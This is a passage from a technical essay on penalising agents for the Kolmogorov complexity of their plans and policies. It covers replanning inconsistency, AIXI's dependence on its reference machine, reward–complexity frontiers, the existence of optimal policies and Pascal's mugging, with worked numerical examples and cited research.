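Planners normally use dynamic programming to avoid comparing whole plans. They work out the best last move from each square, then the best move before that, and so on back to the start. In the 60-by-60 room, this takes about 425,000 calculations, one for each square and time. But this method works only if a plan's score is a sum of separate contributions from each step, and Stefansson and Johansson proved that K is not such a sum.

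Suppose that K(x₁…x_T) = h₁(x₁) + … + h_T(x_T) for every sequence of zeros and ones. Some sequence x has a complexity of at least T, because there are fewer programs shorter than T bits than there are sequences of length T. Let x′ be the same sequence with every 0 and 1 swapped. A short, fixed addition to any program for x′ makes it print x, so x is at most a constant more complex than x′, and the complexity of x′ is at least T minus that constant. The complexities of x and x′ therefore add up to at least 2T minus that constant.

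At each position, one of the two sequences has a 0 and the other has a 1, so the sum of their complexities contains each hᵢ(0) and each hᵢ(1) exactly once. The sum of the complexities of "all zeros" and "all ones" contains the same terms, so the two sums must be equal. This is a contradiction, because for a million symbols the first sum is about two million bits and the second is less than a hundred bits plus a constant. The second is so small because "all zeros" and "all ones" each need only a loop and a number.

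The proof rules out a charge that depends only on the action and when it occurs. It does not rule out a charge that also depends on the earlier actions. If we count the empty plan as free, then

K(a₁…a_T) = Σ_t [K(a₁…a_t) − K(a₁…a_{t−1})]

so the agent can charge each action for the bits it adds to the plan so far. Some of these charges are refunds, because "right a million times" has a shorter description than "right 999,983 times". Working backwards is still possible in principle, but over every possible history of actions instead of every square. For 118 moves, there are about 3 × 10⁸² histories.

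An agent can go wrong if it replans partway through and recalculates the complexity penalty for only the remaining actions. Suppose it works two shifts, and in each it can either idle for no reward or carry out an intricate routine for a reward of 0.8. The routine takes 100 bits to describe. A plan to do it twice takes 105 bits, since the second shift needs only an instruction to repeat it, and a plan to do it in only one shift also takes 105. A plan to idle in both takes 5. With a penalty of λ = 0.01 per bit, the scores are 1.6 − 1.05 = 0.55 for doing the routine twice, −0.25 for doing it once, and −0.05 for idling throughout, so the agent plans to do it twice.

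After the first shift, an agent that penalises only the complexity of its remaining actions scores the routine at 0.8 − 1.00 = −0.20 and idling at −0.05, so it switches to idling. By its original scoring it ends up with −0.25, which is worse than if it had never started. An agent that still counts the first shift compares 0.55 with −0.25 and carries on with the routine. Stefansson and Johansson study robots that plan only once, so this problem does not affect them, and leave replanning and environments that involve chance to future work.

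### Paying for a whole policy

In a world with chance events, a policy can produce many different action sequences, so it matters whether the complexity penalty applies to the actions the agent carries out or to the policy itself.

A penalty on the complexity of the actions that the agent carries out can be part of an ordinary utility function, because the history includes those actions. We can define the utility of a history as its total reward minus λ times the complexity of its actions, and the agent maximises expected utility. AIXI could do the same if we subtracted the penalty from the sum of future rewards in its formula. Such an agent has no reason to abandon its plan later, provided it always scores complete histories.

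A penalty on the whole policy also depends on actions the agent never takes. Suppose an agent will enter one of two equally likely branches and must choose L or R there. L earns 0.2 more than R in the first branch and 0.05 less in the second. The policies "always L" and "always R" take 5 bits each, and a policy with different actions in the two branches takes 12. Let λ be 0.005.

| Action in first branch, second branch | Expected reward compared with "always L" | Bits | Reward minus penalty |
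|---|---|---|---|
| L, L | 0 | 5 | −0.025 |
| L, R | 0.025 | 12 | −0.035 |
| R, R | −0.075 | 5 | −0.100 |
| R, L | −0.100 | 12 | −0.160 |

The agent chooses "always L". Switching to R in the second branch would gain 0.05 only half the time, for an expected gain of 0.025, while the seven extra bits would add a certain penalty of 0.035. If the agent reaches the second branch and reconsiders, the gain from R is a certain 0.05, which is more than the penalty. It now prefers R, even though it has learned nothing that its original plan didn't account for.

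The agent changes its mind because its discovery doubles the expected gain but leaves the penalty unchanged. If it were penalised only for the action it took, say 5 bits for L and 12 for R in the second branch, the expected penalty would double too. The extra penalty for R would be 0.0175 before the discovery and 0.035 after it, while the gain would be 0.025 before and 0.05 after, so the agent would plan to take R and then take it. With a penalty on the whole policy, the agent can avoid changing its mind only if it cannot revise its policy, or if it keeps using the scores in the table after it knows which branch it is in.

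No utility function over histories can reproduce the ranking in the table. In the second branch, L ranks above R in the first two rows but below it in the last two. The possible histories in that branch are the same in all four rows, which differ only in what the agent would have done in the first branch. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an agent's objective. They proved the related result that objectives that add a term for the policy itself to the reward can express some tasks that ordinary reward functions cannot.

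*BASIL* (2025) applies a penalty to the whole policy in practice. It evolves policies made of if–then rules and scores each policy by its average reward minus λ times the total number of conditions in its rules. A rule counts in full even if it never applied in any of the test episodes. If the winning rules then run unchanged, the agent cannot revise its policy later.

### Learning to act in compressible ways

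Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, trained agents that are penalised for each action according to how much it lengthens the description of their recent actions. The agents build on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm that also gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly. One agent, LZ-SAC, compresses its recent actions with the ordinary file compressor LZ4, with and without the newest one, and subtracts the weighted difference in length from its reward. LZ4 replaces a repeated stretch of data with a pointer to an earlier copy, so a regular stride incurs only a small penalty. Another agent, SPAC, trains a neural network to predict its next action from its previous ones, and is penalised more for actions to which the network assigns low probability.

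Each agent trained five times, from different random starting points, on eight control tasks with simulated bodies, such as making a two-legged walker run. LZ-SAC learned faster than plain SAC on most tasks and often ended with a higher reward. On the running and hopping tasks, SPAC got about three quarters of LZ-SAC's reward, but its behaviour was simpler. It held some joints still for the whole episode and switched others back and forth between two extremes.

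In another test, the agent chose its first 15 actions normally, and then the compressor or the prediction network generated the rest without any information about the body's position. The sequences from LZ4 did better than random actions, and in the running tasks they came close to those from the trained network. This supports the idea that running has compressible solutions. The evidence on robustness is weaker. When Saanum and colleagues added noise to the observations, LZ-SAC earned the most reward, but it kept only 28 per cent of its normal reward, compared with 30 per cent for SAC.

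Later experiments did not confirm the advantage in reward. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested LZ-SAC and SPAC again, with 20 random starting points per task. Both scored below plain SAC on all eight tasks, five of which Saanum and colleagues had also used. For a four-legged walker, the averages were 595 for LZ-SAC, 505 for SPAC and 738 for SAC. Some of the gaps are within the margin of error, but a penalty on the complexity of actions does not seem to raise reward in general.

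The same paper proposes an agent that earns a bonus when its states and actions are predictable from what came before. This agent did better than SAC on five of the eight tasks. However, the version in the main experiments puts only a millionth of the total weight on predictable actions and the rest on predictable states, so its success provides little evidence about penalties on plans.

A body has to respond to what is happening to it to keep its balance, so its actions may look irregular to anyone who sees only the actions. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) therefore penalises only the information needed to describe the actions once the states are known. On a simulated humanoid walking task, its agent scored 479, compared with 317 for SAC and 1 for LZ-SAC. Raising the penalty's weight a hundredfold halved the compressed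 size of a walker's recorded movements. The paper predicts that any such penalty will do harm in games like poker, where a player needs to be unpredictable.

Developers of language-model agents often measure a plan's complexity more crudely, by its length. *FrogNano* (2026) describes training a small coding agent that receives a reward of 1 for solving a task with at most N tokens (short pieces of text), and 1 − α ln(n/N) for solving it with n tokens when n is greater than N. Failed attempts receive zero whatever their length. If the reward also penalised longer failures, the agent could improve its score on a hard task by giving up early.

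Length is a poor measure of a plan's complexity, since a long plan can be very regular. Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL*, build a dictionary of short sequences of steps that recur in an agent's successful runs, such as "explore, then take". They penalise each successful run by the number of dictionary entries needed to write it out. This is the same as penalising length when every entry is a single step.

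The two penalties were compared on small language models in three text-based environments. In household tasks of an unfamiliar kind, the success rate was 80 per cent with no penalty, 92 per cent with the length penalty and 93 per cent with the dictionary penalty. In a cooking game, the rates were 75, 64 and 82 per cent. Most failures under the length penalty involved burnt food: the recipe called for a cooked ingredient, and the agent cooked one that was already cooked. Unlike the household tasks, the cooking game does not let the agent undo such a mistake.

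The dictionary comes from the agent's successes across many tasks, so a run gets a smaller penalty if the agent uses the same sequences of steps elsewhere. Over training, the penalty for one run therefore depends on what the agent does in other situations, as it does when the penalty applies to a whole policy.

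## Is the exchange rate between utility and bits well defined?

The exchange rate λ is well defined only relative to a scale for utility and a machine for measuring complexity. Expected utility theory does not determine the scale, and nobody has found a convincing way to single out one machine. Even with both fixed, an agent penalised for complexity will never pick some policies that an agent with a limit on complexity would pick. In this section the penalty applies to the whole policy, so the agent maximises V(π) − λK(π), but the same problems arise if it applies to a plan.

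### Utility has no natural unit

Suppose policy x has a value of 0.80 and a complexity of 120 bits, while policy y has a value of 0.70 and a complexity of 110 bits. With λ = 0.005, x scores 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 and y scores 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, so the agent picks x. Dividing all utilities by 10 doesn't change the agent's preferences between lotteries. But if λ stays at 0.005, x now scores 0.08 − 0.60 = −0.52 and y scores 0.07 − 0.55 = −0.48, so the agent picks y.

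To keep the original choice, we have to divide λ by 10 as well. In general, if we replace V with aV + b, λ must become aλ. The constant b makes no difference, because it shifts every policy's score equally.

The usual representation theorems cannot determine the exchange rate λ, because they start from preferences between lotteries over outcomes, which don't include the length of a policy. We could also ask the agent how it trades value against length. If it is indifferent between gaining 0.05 in value and shortening its policy by ten bits, its λ is 0.005 per bit. But this only measures a rate the agent already has, and it assumes that ten bits matter as much in a short policy as in a long one.

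Another option is to set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, so that λ is the fraction of the utility range that the agent will give up to save one bit. The exchange rate then depends on which outcomes are possible. If an outcome twice as good as the old best becomes available, all the old utilities halve, and if λ stays the same, the penalty per bit doubles relative to them.

Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, derive a link between utility and information from a few axioms about an agent that chooses at random. They assume that gains in utility add up, and that the agent is more likely to choose options with higher utility. It follows that the difference in utility between options A and B is

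U(A) − U(B) = α log [P(A) / P(B)]

where P is the probability that the agent chooses each option. If it chooses A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, A is better by α log 4, or 2α with logarithms to base 2. Ortega and Braun call α a conversion factor between utility and information, but their axioms allow it to be any positive number.

They look to physics for a more concrete value. A gas particle in a box can represent a probability distribution, and halving the box's volume corresponds to one bit of information. At room temperature, this takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work. This gives a conversion rate between joules and bits, but someone still has to decide how much utility a joule is worth. The rate also measures the work needed to change what a memory represents, which is different from the length of a program.

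The same exchange rate can be high in one task and low in another. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross two grid worlds, with a penalty β for each unit of information about their position that they used to choose actions. They varied β from 0 to 5 in both worlds. Falling into a hole loses the agent 10 points in one world, and stepping off a cliff loses it 100 in the other. At β = 5, it is worth using up to 2 units of information to avoid a hole and up to 20 to avoid the cliff.

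Statistical learning can supply a rate from the amount of data, but that depends on a theory of learning, not on the agent's utilities.

### A different machine can reverse the choice

Suppose the utility scale is fixed and λ is 0.005. By the invariance theorem, switching from one suitable machine to another changes each policy's complexity by at most some constant c. One policy's complexity can rise by c while another's falls by c, so the difference between their complexities can change by up to 2c.

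| Policy | Value | Bits on U | Score on U | Bits on U′ | Score on U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.80 | 120 | 0.200 | 125 | 0.175 |
| y | 0.70 | 110 | 0.150 | 95 | 0.225 |

At this rate, x's extra 0.10 in value is worth 20 bits. On machine U, x is only 10 bits longer than y, so the agent picks x. On U′, x is 30 bits longer, so the agent picks y, although the environment and the agent's utilities are the same.

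The choice is stable if the winner's lead is greater than 2λc. On U, x leads by 0.05, so the choice is guaranteed to be stable only if c is less than 5 bits, which is very small. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's view that the estimates from "reasonable" machines should agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, and his conclusion that the complexity of *War and Peace* is as good as unique. A few hundred bits hardly matter for a long novel, but at λ = 0.005, 200 bits count as much as the entire range of utility from 0 to 1.

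Lowering λ makes the choice less dependent on the machine. If c is 200, x is certain to win on both machines when λ is below 0.10/(10 + 400), or about 0.00024. As λ approaches zero, the policy with the higher value wins on every machine.

For any computable policy, however, someone can design a machine that makes the agent follow it at a fixed λ. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes the trick for strings, which is to add one very short program to an existing machine that makes it run a long program of one's choice. The version for agents is a machine that outputs a chosen policy z when its program is "1". Every other program must begin with 300 zeros, after which the machine runs the rest as U would.

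Policy z now takes one bit, and every other policy takes 300 bits more than before. If values lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 0.005, every other policy scores below −0.5, while z scores at least −0.005, so the agent follows z even if z is worthless. The machine still satisfies the invariance theorem, because it can run any program for U at a fixed extra length. If z took fewer than 300 bits on U, no policy's length differs between the two machines by more than 300 bits, which is within Kolmogorov's margin.

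### AIXI's own dependence on the machine

AIXI has no penalty on policies, but its prior weights depend on K and therefore on the machine. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) divides the weights 2^(−K) by their sum so that they add up to 1. If a new machine changes each K by at most c, each weight before normalisation changes by at most a factor of 2^c, and so does the sum, so a normalised weight can change by a factor of up to 4^c.

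Changing the machine does little harm to an ideal predictor. By Solomonoff's bound, if the true environment takes 100 more bits to describe on the new machine, the limit on total squared error rises by only about 35. But Li and Teng prove that an approximate predictor can do much worse. Its total error can grow in proportion to η · 2^(K(μ)), where μ is the true environment and η measures how far the approximation departs from the ideal predictor overall. Ten extra bits in K(μ) multiply this term by 1,024.

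An agent that acts can go wrong even when nothing is approximated. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no equivalent of the invariance theorem. For any computable policy π, they construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow π as long as its expected reward stays above a small ε.

The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and adds an environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν behaves exactly like ξ, but after the first departure it gives zero reward forever. The new prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, so the agent assigns ν probability 1/(1 + ε). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected value of departing from π is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore stays with π and, as in the earlier example of a feared disaster, never learns that departing would not have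 ended its rewards.

If π correctly predicts every third bit of a sequence and gets the others wrong, this AIXI earns a third of the possible reward, while an agent that guesses at random earns half.

Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference" prior for an agent with two possible actions and a lifetime of m cycles. The machine reads m extra bits before each program, and each bit determines whether the agent's action is swapped in one cycle. Under the resulting prior, both actions are equally likely to reach the environment, whatever the agent chooses. Every policy therefore has the same value, so AIXI has no reason to prefer one over another.

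These results also undermine Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which uses the same weights. An AIXI built with one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses another. This happens when the second machine puts nearly all the weight on an environment where that AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward. There is also a machine for which "do nothing" scores within ε of the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

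Pareto optimality doesn't depend on weights, but it gives no reason to prefer AIXI to other policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this condition, since for any rival there is an environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival.

AIXI does not explore enough to correct a bad prior. Leike and Hutter point to a modified agent that explores more. Its average performance approaches the best possible on any machine, though it has to take actions that it expects to lose it a lot of reward. More exploration would not help an agent with a complexity penalty. In the example of x and y, the agent already knows both values exactly, and no observation could show whether y "really" takes 95 bits or 110.

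### Attempts to settle on a machine

One proposal is to choose a reference machine and accept another machine only if each can imitate the other with little extra program length. This would exclude some rigged machines, but as Leike and Hutter object, someone still has to choose the reference machine. The test can also be too lenient. The dogmatic machine for ε = 0.001 needs only about 10 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. When the reference machine imitates the dogmatic one, the extra length mainly describes the reference machine, π and ε, and this description can be short if π is "do nothing".

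Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine. He let universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter simulations more likely, and looked for stable long-run probabilities to use as weights. Leike and Hutter report that no such probabilities exist. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) suggests ruling out "unnatural" machines, using those behind the dogmatic and indifference priors as examples.

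We could also average over all universal machines. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that this produces the same class of priors as using single machines. The result then depends on how much weight each machine gets, so we have to choose the weights instead of a machine. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) observes that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a scheme for encoding programs, and that it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is. This may narrow the options, but more than one would remain.

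In a different reply, *responses to all criticisms of aixi* argues that dependence on the choice of machine is not a defect, because the choice encodes some of what the agent knows. It also argues that an agent that avoids exploring because it considers the risk too high behaves reasonably, and that suitable data can still correct its mistakes.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) develop a similar idea in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They accept that any prior can count as a preference for simplicity, since a suitable code gives short names to whatever the prior favours. So they measure how accessible information is from a particular "vantage point", which includes everything already available there. For someone who has memorised *Hamlet*, the three words "Text of Hamlet" specify the whole play.

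This gives a penalty on policies a concrete meaning, because K(π) becomes the number of bits needed to specify π to this particular agent, given the software and data it already has. An agent with a chess program installed can specify the policy "play the program's moves" in a few bits, however long the program is. But two agents with the same utilities and the same λ may then choose differently, and an agent's choices may change when it installs new software.

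*Realism about the external world* (2026) takes the strictest position, that a theory should predict only what holds for every universal machine. Useful statements about prediction meet this standard, but the machine with 300 zeros shows that, at a fixed λ, no statement about which policy a penalised agent will choose can meet it.

In practice, researchers use a fixed code. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines the description length of a policy relative to a fixed family of codes. Saanum and colleagues justify using the file compressor LZ4 by noting that its rules stay the same throughout training, whereas a penalty based on a neural network changes as the network learns.

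Fixing a code makes the penalty definite, but the penalty then also depends on the code's quirks. Stefansson and Johansson's block method gave two equally simple routes complexities 56 bits apart, which at λ = 0.005 would make their penalties differ by 0.28 units of utility.

### A price for bits or a limit on bits

Even if everyone agrees on the utilities and the machine, a penalty can pass over a compromise that a limit would select, as it did with the three plans in the previous section. Here is a similar case with policies:

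| Policy | Bits | Value | Score at λ = 0.02 | Score at λ = 0.05 | Score at λ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| B | 20 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| C | 30 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −1.4 |

The agent prefers B to A only if λ is below 0.03, and prefers B to C only if λ is above 0.07, so no λ makes it pick B. An agent that maximises value with a limit of 20 bits does pick B.

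The reward–complexity frontier plots the highest attainable value against the number of bits allowed. A penalty selects the point on this curve that a straight line of slope λ touches first when lowered from above. The line between A and C passes through 0.5 at 20 bits, and B lies below it at 0.3, so a line lowered from above always touches A or C before B. A penalty can select any point on a frontier whose slope steadily decreases, but it cannot select a point that lies below a line joining two other points on the frontier.

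Tossing a coin between A and C would give an average value of 0.5, which is better than B. The average complexity of the policy the agent ends up following would also be 20 bits. But a description of the whole procedure has to include both A and C, so it could take about 40 bits, and a penalty on K would apply to all of them.

Wu and Sims measure complexity differently, by the mutual information between the agent's position and its actions. This is zero if the agent acts the same way everywhere, however intricate its behaviour. For a single decision in which the probabilities of the situations are fixed, tossing a coin to choose between two policies never gives more mutual information than the average of the two, so the frontier has no dents. In tasks with many steps, the policy also affects which situations arise, so this guarantee no longer holds in general. The return rose with complexity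 in both of Wu and Sims's worlds, but they traced the frontiers by training agents at different values of β, which would skip over any dents.

With Kolmogorov complexity, dents can be large. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, study how well a short description can approximate a given string x. They define

d_x(r) = min { d(x, y) : C(y) ≤ r }

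where d(x, y) measures how badly y represents x, and C is a version of Kolmogorov complexity that does not require self-delimiting programs. To turn this into a planning problem, suppose the agent knows a sequence x of n zeros and ones and earns 1 for each action that matches it. If d is the share of mismatches, the best plan of at most r bits earns n(1 − d_x(r)).

Claude Shannon's original rate–distortion theory describes the average over sequences from a random source, and yields a single smooth curve for each source. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the curves for individual sequences can take almost any shape that meets a few mild conditions. In one of their examples, the share of mismatches suddenly drops from a third to a sixth. Their formulas give approximately these values for a long sequence:

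| Limit on the plan's complexity, as a share of n | Best share of matches |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 63% |
| just under 8.2% | 67% |
| just over 8.2% | 83% |
| 73% | 100% |

An agent with a complexity penalty never chooses the plans on much of this curve. If the penalty is more than about 3.8 matches per bit, its best plan matches less than 55 per cent of the sequence and has a complexity of at most 0.6 per cent of n. At a slightly lower penalty, it switches to the plan that matches 83 per cent. No penalty makes it choose the plan that matches 63 per cent, which an agent with a complexity limit of 5 per cent of n would follow. Vereshchagin and Vitányi also show that the average of the individual curves can come close to Shannon's curve. A designer who cares about average performance over many tasks may therefore face a smooth frontier even if the frontiers for single tasks have large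 dents.

Kolmogorov limited model complexity when he applied complexity to statistics. As *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains, his "structure function" gives the best fit to the data that a model can achieve at each maximum complexity. This leaves open which maximum to use, but the shape of the curve may suggest one. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe an experiment on a picture of a cross with added noise, with complexity estimated by an ordinary compression algorithm. The noisy picture took about 3,100 bits to reproduce exactly. The curve levelled off sharply at about 250 bits, where the best approximation differed from the noiseless cross in only three pixels. Rescaling utility would not move such a bend, so an agent could use it to choose a policy without an exchange rate. But a frontier may have several bends or none, and extra bits beyond a bend may still increase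 reward.

A limit also avoids the problem of units, because multiplying every utility by 10 doesn't change which policy of at most 20 bits is best. In some problems, a limit even determines an exchange rate. Ortega and Braun turn limits on information into penalties using Lagrange multipliers, a standard method in which the multiplier is the rate at which utility increases as the limit is loosened. This rate scales with the utilities, but it differs from task to task. In the example with A, B and C, no such rate exists for the limit of 20 bits.

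A limit still depends on the machine. If B takes 21 bits on another machine, an agent with a 20-bit limit has to use A instead and loses 0.3 in value because of a single bit. This dependence is easiest to justify when the limit is a real device's memory, because the policy then has to fit in that memory when written in the code the device runs.

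## Does a best policy exist, and can it be computed?

If value has an upper limit, an agent that maximises V(π) − λK(π) always has a best policy, because the penalty on a sufficiently complex policy outweighs any value it could add. Suppose V lies between 0 and 1 and λ is positive, and take any policy π₀. If K(π) exceeds K(π₀) by more than 1/λ bits, the penalty for π is more than 1 higher but its value is at most 1 higher, so π scores below π₀. Only policies with K(π) of at most K(π₀) + 1/λ bits could do better. Finitely many programs are that short, so one of the policies they describe has the highest score.

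With λ = 0.005, for example, a longer policy can gain at most 0.4 in value over a 10-bit policy with a value of 0.6. The penalty for 80 extra bits cancels that gain, so no policy longer than 90 bits can beat it. That leaves a finite number of programs to compare, though there may be up to 2⁹¹ of them. The proof also works for plans. It requires V to have an upper limit, but assumes nothing else about the environment or about how utility depends on the history.

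The best policy under a complexity penalty is always computable, since a policy without a program has infinite complexity. This rules out AIXI's own policy, which *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves is incomputable for every choice of universal machine. If a program did compute it, there would be a computable environment that runs this program and gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do. After the first departure, the environment gives a reward of 1 per cycle forever. AIXI assigns this environment some positive weight w, so it always expects at least w from departing. But it receives no reward while following its own policy, so it eventually expects less than w from continuing. It should then depart, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

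A program can contain a table of AIXI's choices for the first m cycles. If the agent discounts later rewards, programs with longer tables get arbitrarily close to AIXI's value but never reach it. So there is no best computable policy unless complexity is penalised, and any positive penalty weight λ is enough for one to exist.

### An agent that always gains by waiting

Some utilities have no best policy unless we add a penalty. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to utilities other than total reward and give an example in which an agent receives a single payoff the first time it takes a certain action. The payoff is 1 − 1/n if it first takes the action at step n, and zero if it never does. Acting at step 10 yields 0.9 and acting at step 1,000 yields 0.999, so whichever step the agent plans to act at, acting one step later is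 better.

If we subtract λK(π), the agent stops waiting at some point. Suppose the policies "act at step n" have the following lengths:

| n | Bits | Payoff | Score at λ = 0.005 | Score at λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 0.9 | 0.830 | 0.8986 |
| 973 | 22 | 0.99897 | 0.889 | 0.9968 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 0.999 | 0.914 | 0.9973 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 19 | almost 1 | 0.905 | 0.9981 |

At the higher penalty, the agent acts at step 1,000 rather than step 973, which comes sooner but takes longer to describe. At the lower penalty, it waits for 10¹⁰⁰ steps, because the penalty applies to the program's length, not its running time. In general, moving from step n to a later one gains less than 1/n, so once n reaches 1/λ, no later step is worth an extra bit. But a later step that takes no more bits is always better, so the agent acts at the latest step it can describe in the bits it uses.

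Wyeth and Hutter instead guarantee a best policy by requiring the utility to be continuous, which means that histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. More exactly, for any infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities among all histories that share its first n steps must both approach its own utility as n grows. "Wait forever" fails this test because its utility is 0, yet after a million steps of waiting the agent can still get more than 0.999999 by acting.

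Continuity is enough because some sequence of policies has values that approach the highest possible value. The agent has finitely many actions to choose from after each history, so this sequence has a subsequence in which the choice after every history eventually settles. The settled choices form a policy, and by continuity its value is the limit of the subsequence's values, which makes it a best policy. Continuity fails in the waiting example, where the policies "act at step n" settle on "never act" and the value drops from nearly 1 to 0.

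When rewards are bounded and discounted, total utility is a continuous function of the agent's history, because distant rewards barely change the total. For example, suppose that acting at step t earns a reward of 1 − 1/t. Without discounting, the agent always gains by waiting longer, but if each step of delay cuts the reward by 10 per cent, the best time to act is step 4. The usual versions of AIXI therefore have a best policy without a complexity penalty. The penalty does affect whether a best policy exists when utility is bounded but discontinuous, or when the agent must choose among computable policies.

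### Unbounded utility

If utility is unbounded, an agent with a complexity penalty may have no best policy. Suppose the agent names a whole number n and receives utility n, so its score is n − λK(n). Let B(k) be the largest number with a complexity of at most k bits. By naming B(k), the agent scores at least B(k) − λk.

B(k) eventually outgrows every computable function of k. If f is computable, a program can calculate f(1,000) + 1. It has to contain the program for f, which might take 500 bits, and the number 1,000, which takes about 20 more. So f(1,000) + 1 has a complexity of less than 1,000 bits and is at most B(1,000), which makes B(1,000) greater than f(1,000). The same argument works for every large enough k. Since 2λk is computable, B(k) − λk eventually exceeds λk and grows without limit, so n − λK(n) has no maximum.

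A utility of n doesn't require this argument, because ordinary notation already describes n in roughly log n bits. But the argument also covers utilities that grow very slowly, such as log log n, and penalties that grow much faster, such as 2^K. In this game, no penalty that is a computable function of K can keep pace with an unbounded computable utility. If we instead limited the agent's complexity to k bits, its best choice would be to name B(k), though no program can find B(k) for every k.

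When the agent is uncertain about its environment, unbounded utility makes V itself ill-defined. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that feeds numbers into an unknown function and gets utility from the outputs. Its hypotheses include every computable function that fits the outputs so far. The theorem has two conditions:

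- Some computable function gives, for each program, a positive lower bound on the probability of the hypothesis that the program describes. The universal prior meets this condition, because each hypothesis has a weight of at least 2^(−ℓ) if a program of ℓ bits describes it.
- The absolute value of the utility is at least as large as some unbounded computable function.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of any input the agent has not yet tried does not converge. The proof uses hypotheses of the form "the function agrees with all the data so far, and every other input gives an output worth at least B(k)". If such a hypothesis takes k + 200 bits, its weight is 2^(−k−200). But B(k) is eventually greater than 2^(k+200), so infinitely many terms in the sum have an absolute value of at least 1. So a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded.

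*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to policies, with utility depending on the whole infinite sequence of percepts. If a program can certify arbitrarily high utilities from finite beginnings of such sequences, including sequences that start with what the agent has already seen, then the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If a program can also certify arbitrarily low utilities, it is always undefined. Learning doesn't help, because hypotheses with enormous utilities can match any finite set of data. A complexity penalty doesn't help either, because subtracting a finite penalty from an infinite or undefined value leaves it infinite or undefined.

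De Blanc lists four ways to avoid this problem and considers a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest. One could also exclude some computable environments, or let utility depend on something other than percepts, as it does for a person who cares about their family and not just about seeing them. The theorem doesn't apply to utility functions that depend on something other than percepts, but their expected utility may still diverge.

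The fourth way out is an uncomputable utility. De Blanc's example is a utility equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of the percepts, which de Blanc says is unbounded but has a finite expectation. The expectation is finite if the i-th program in a list has a weight of 2^(−i), as in a prior that de Blanc describes. It is infinite if the weights are 2^(−K), which shrink much more slowly along the list. Under those weights, outcomes of complexity k have a total weight of at least about 1/(k log² k), and multiplying this by k and summing over all k gives infinity.

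### Pascal's mugging

A single hypothesis with a huge payoff can dominate an agent's decisions. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused. Here 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below. 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still, yet a very short program can compute it.

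Suppose a world in which the threat is real takes 1,000 bits to describe, and so has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. If the stranger threatened 10¹⁰⁰ people, the expected loss would be about 10⁻²⁰¹ lives, and the agent could safely refuse. But 3↑↑↑↑3 is so large that multiplying it by 10⁻³⁰¹ hardly changes it, so an agent that gives every life equal weight hands over the money. The problem arises even when the stakes are finite. In Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the mugger assures Pascal that the powers in question are strictly finite, and Pascal gives up his wallet.

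A penalty on policies is useless here, because "pay" and "refuse" take about the same number of bits. The stranger might instead kill the people if the agent pays, but with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, this possibility would have to cancel the original threat almost perfectly. If one takes a single bit more to describe than the other, the difference between them still outweighs everything else. Rough cancellation was enough in the earlier game with the twenty $10 notes because the stakes were limited.

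Yudkowsky considered lowering the probability of hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory. This would solve the problem, but it would also favour the hypothesis that distant galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop takes less computation to simulate.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested another adjustment, which became known as the leverage penalty. If a world contains N people, only a few of them can each be in a position to decide the fate of all the others. The chance of being one of those few is therefore at most about 1/N. Multiplying the weight of the hypothesis by this factor gives an expected effect of

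2^(−K) · (1/N) · N = 2^(−K)

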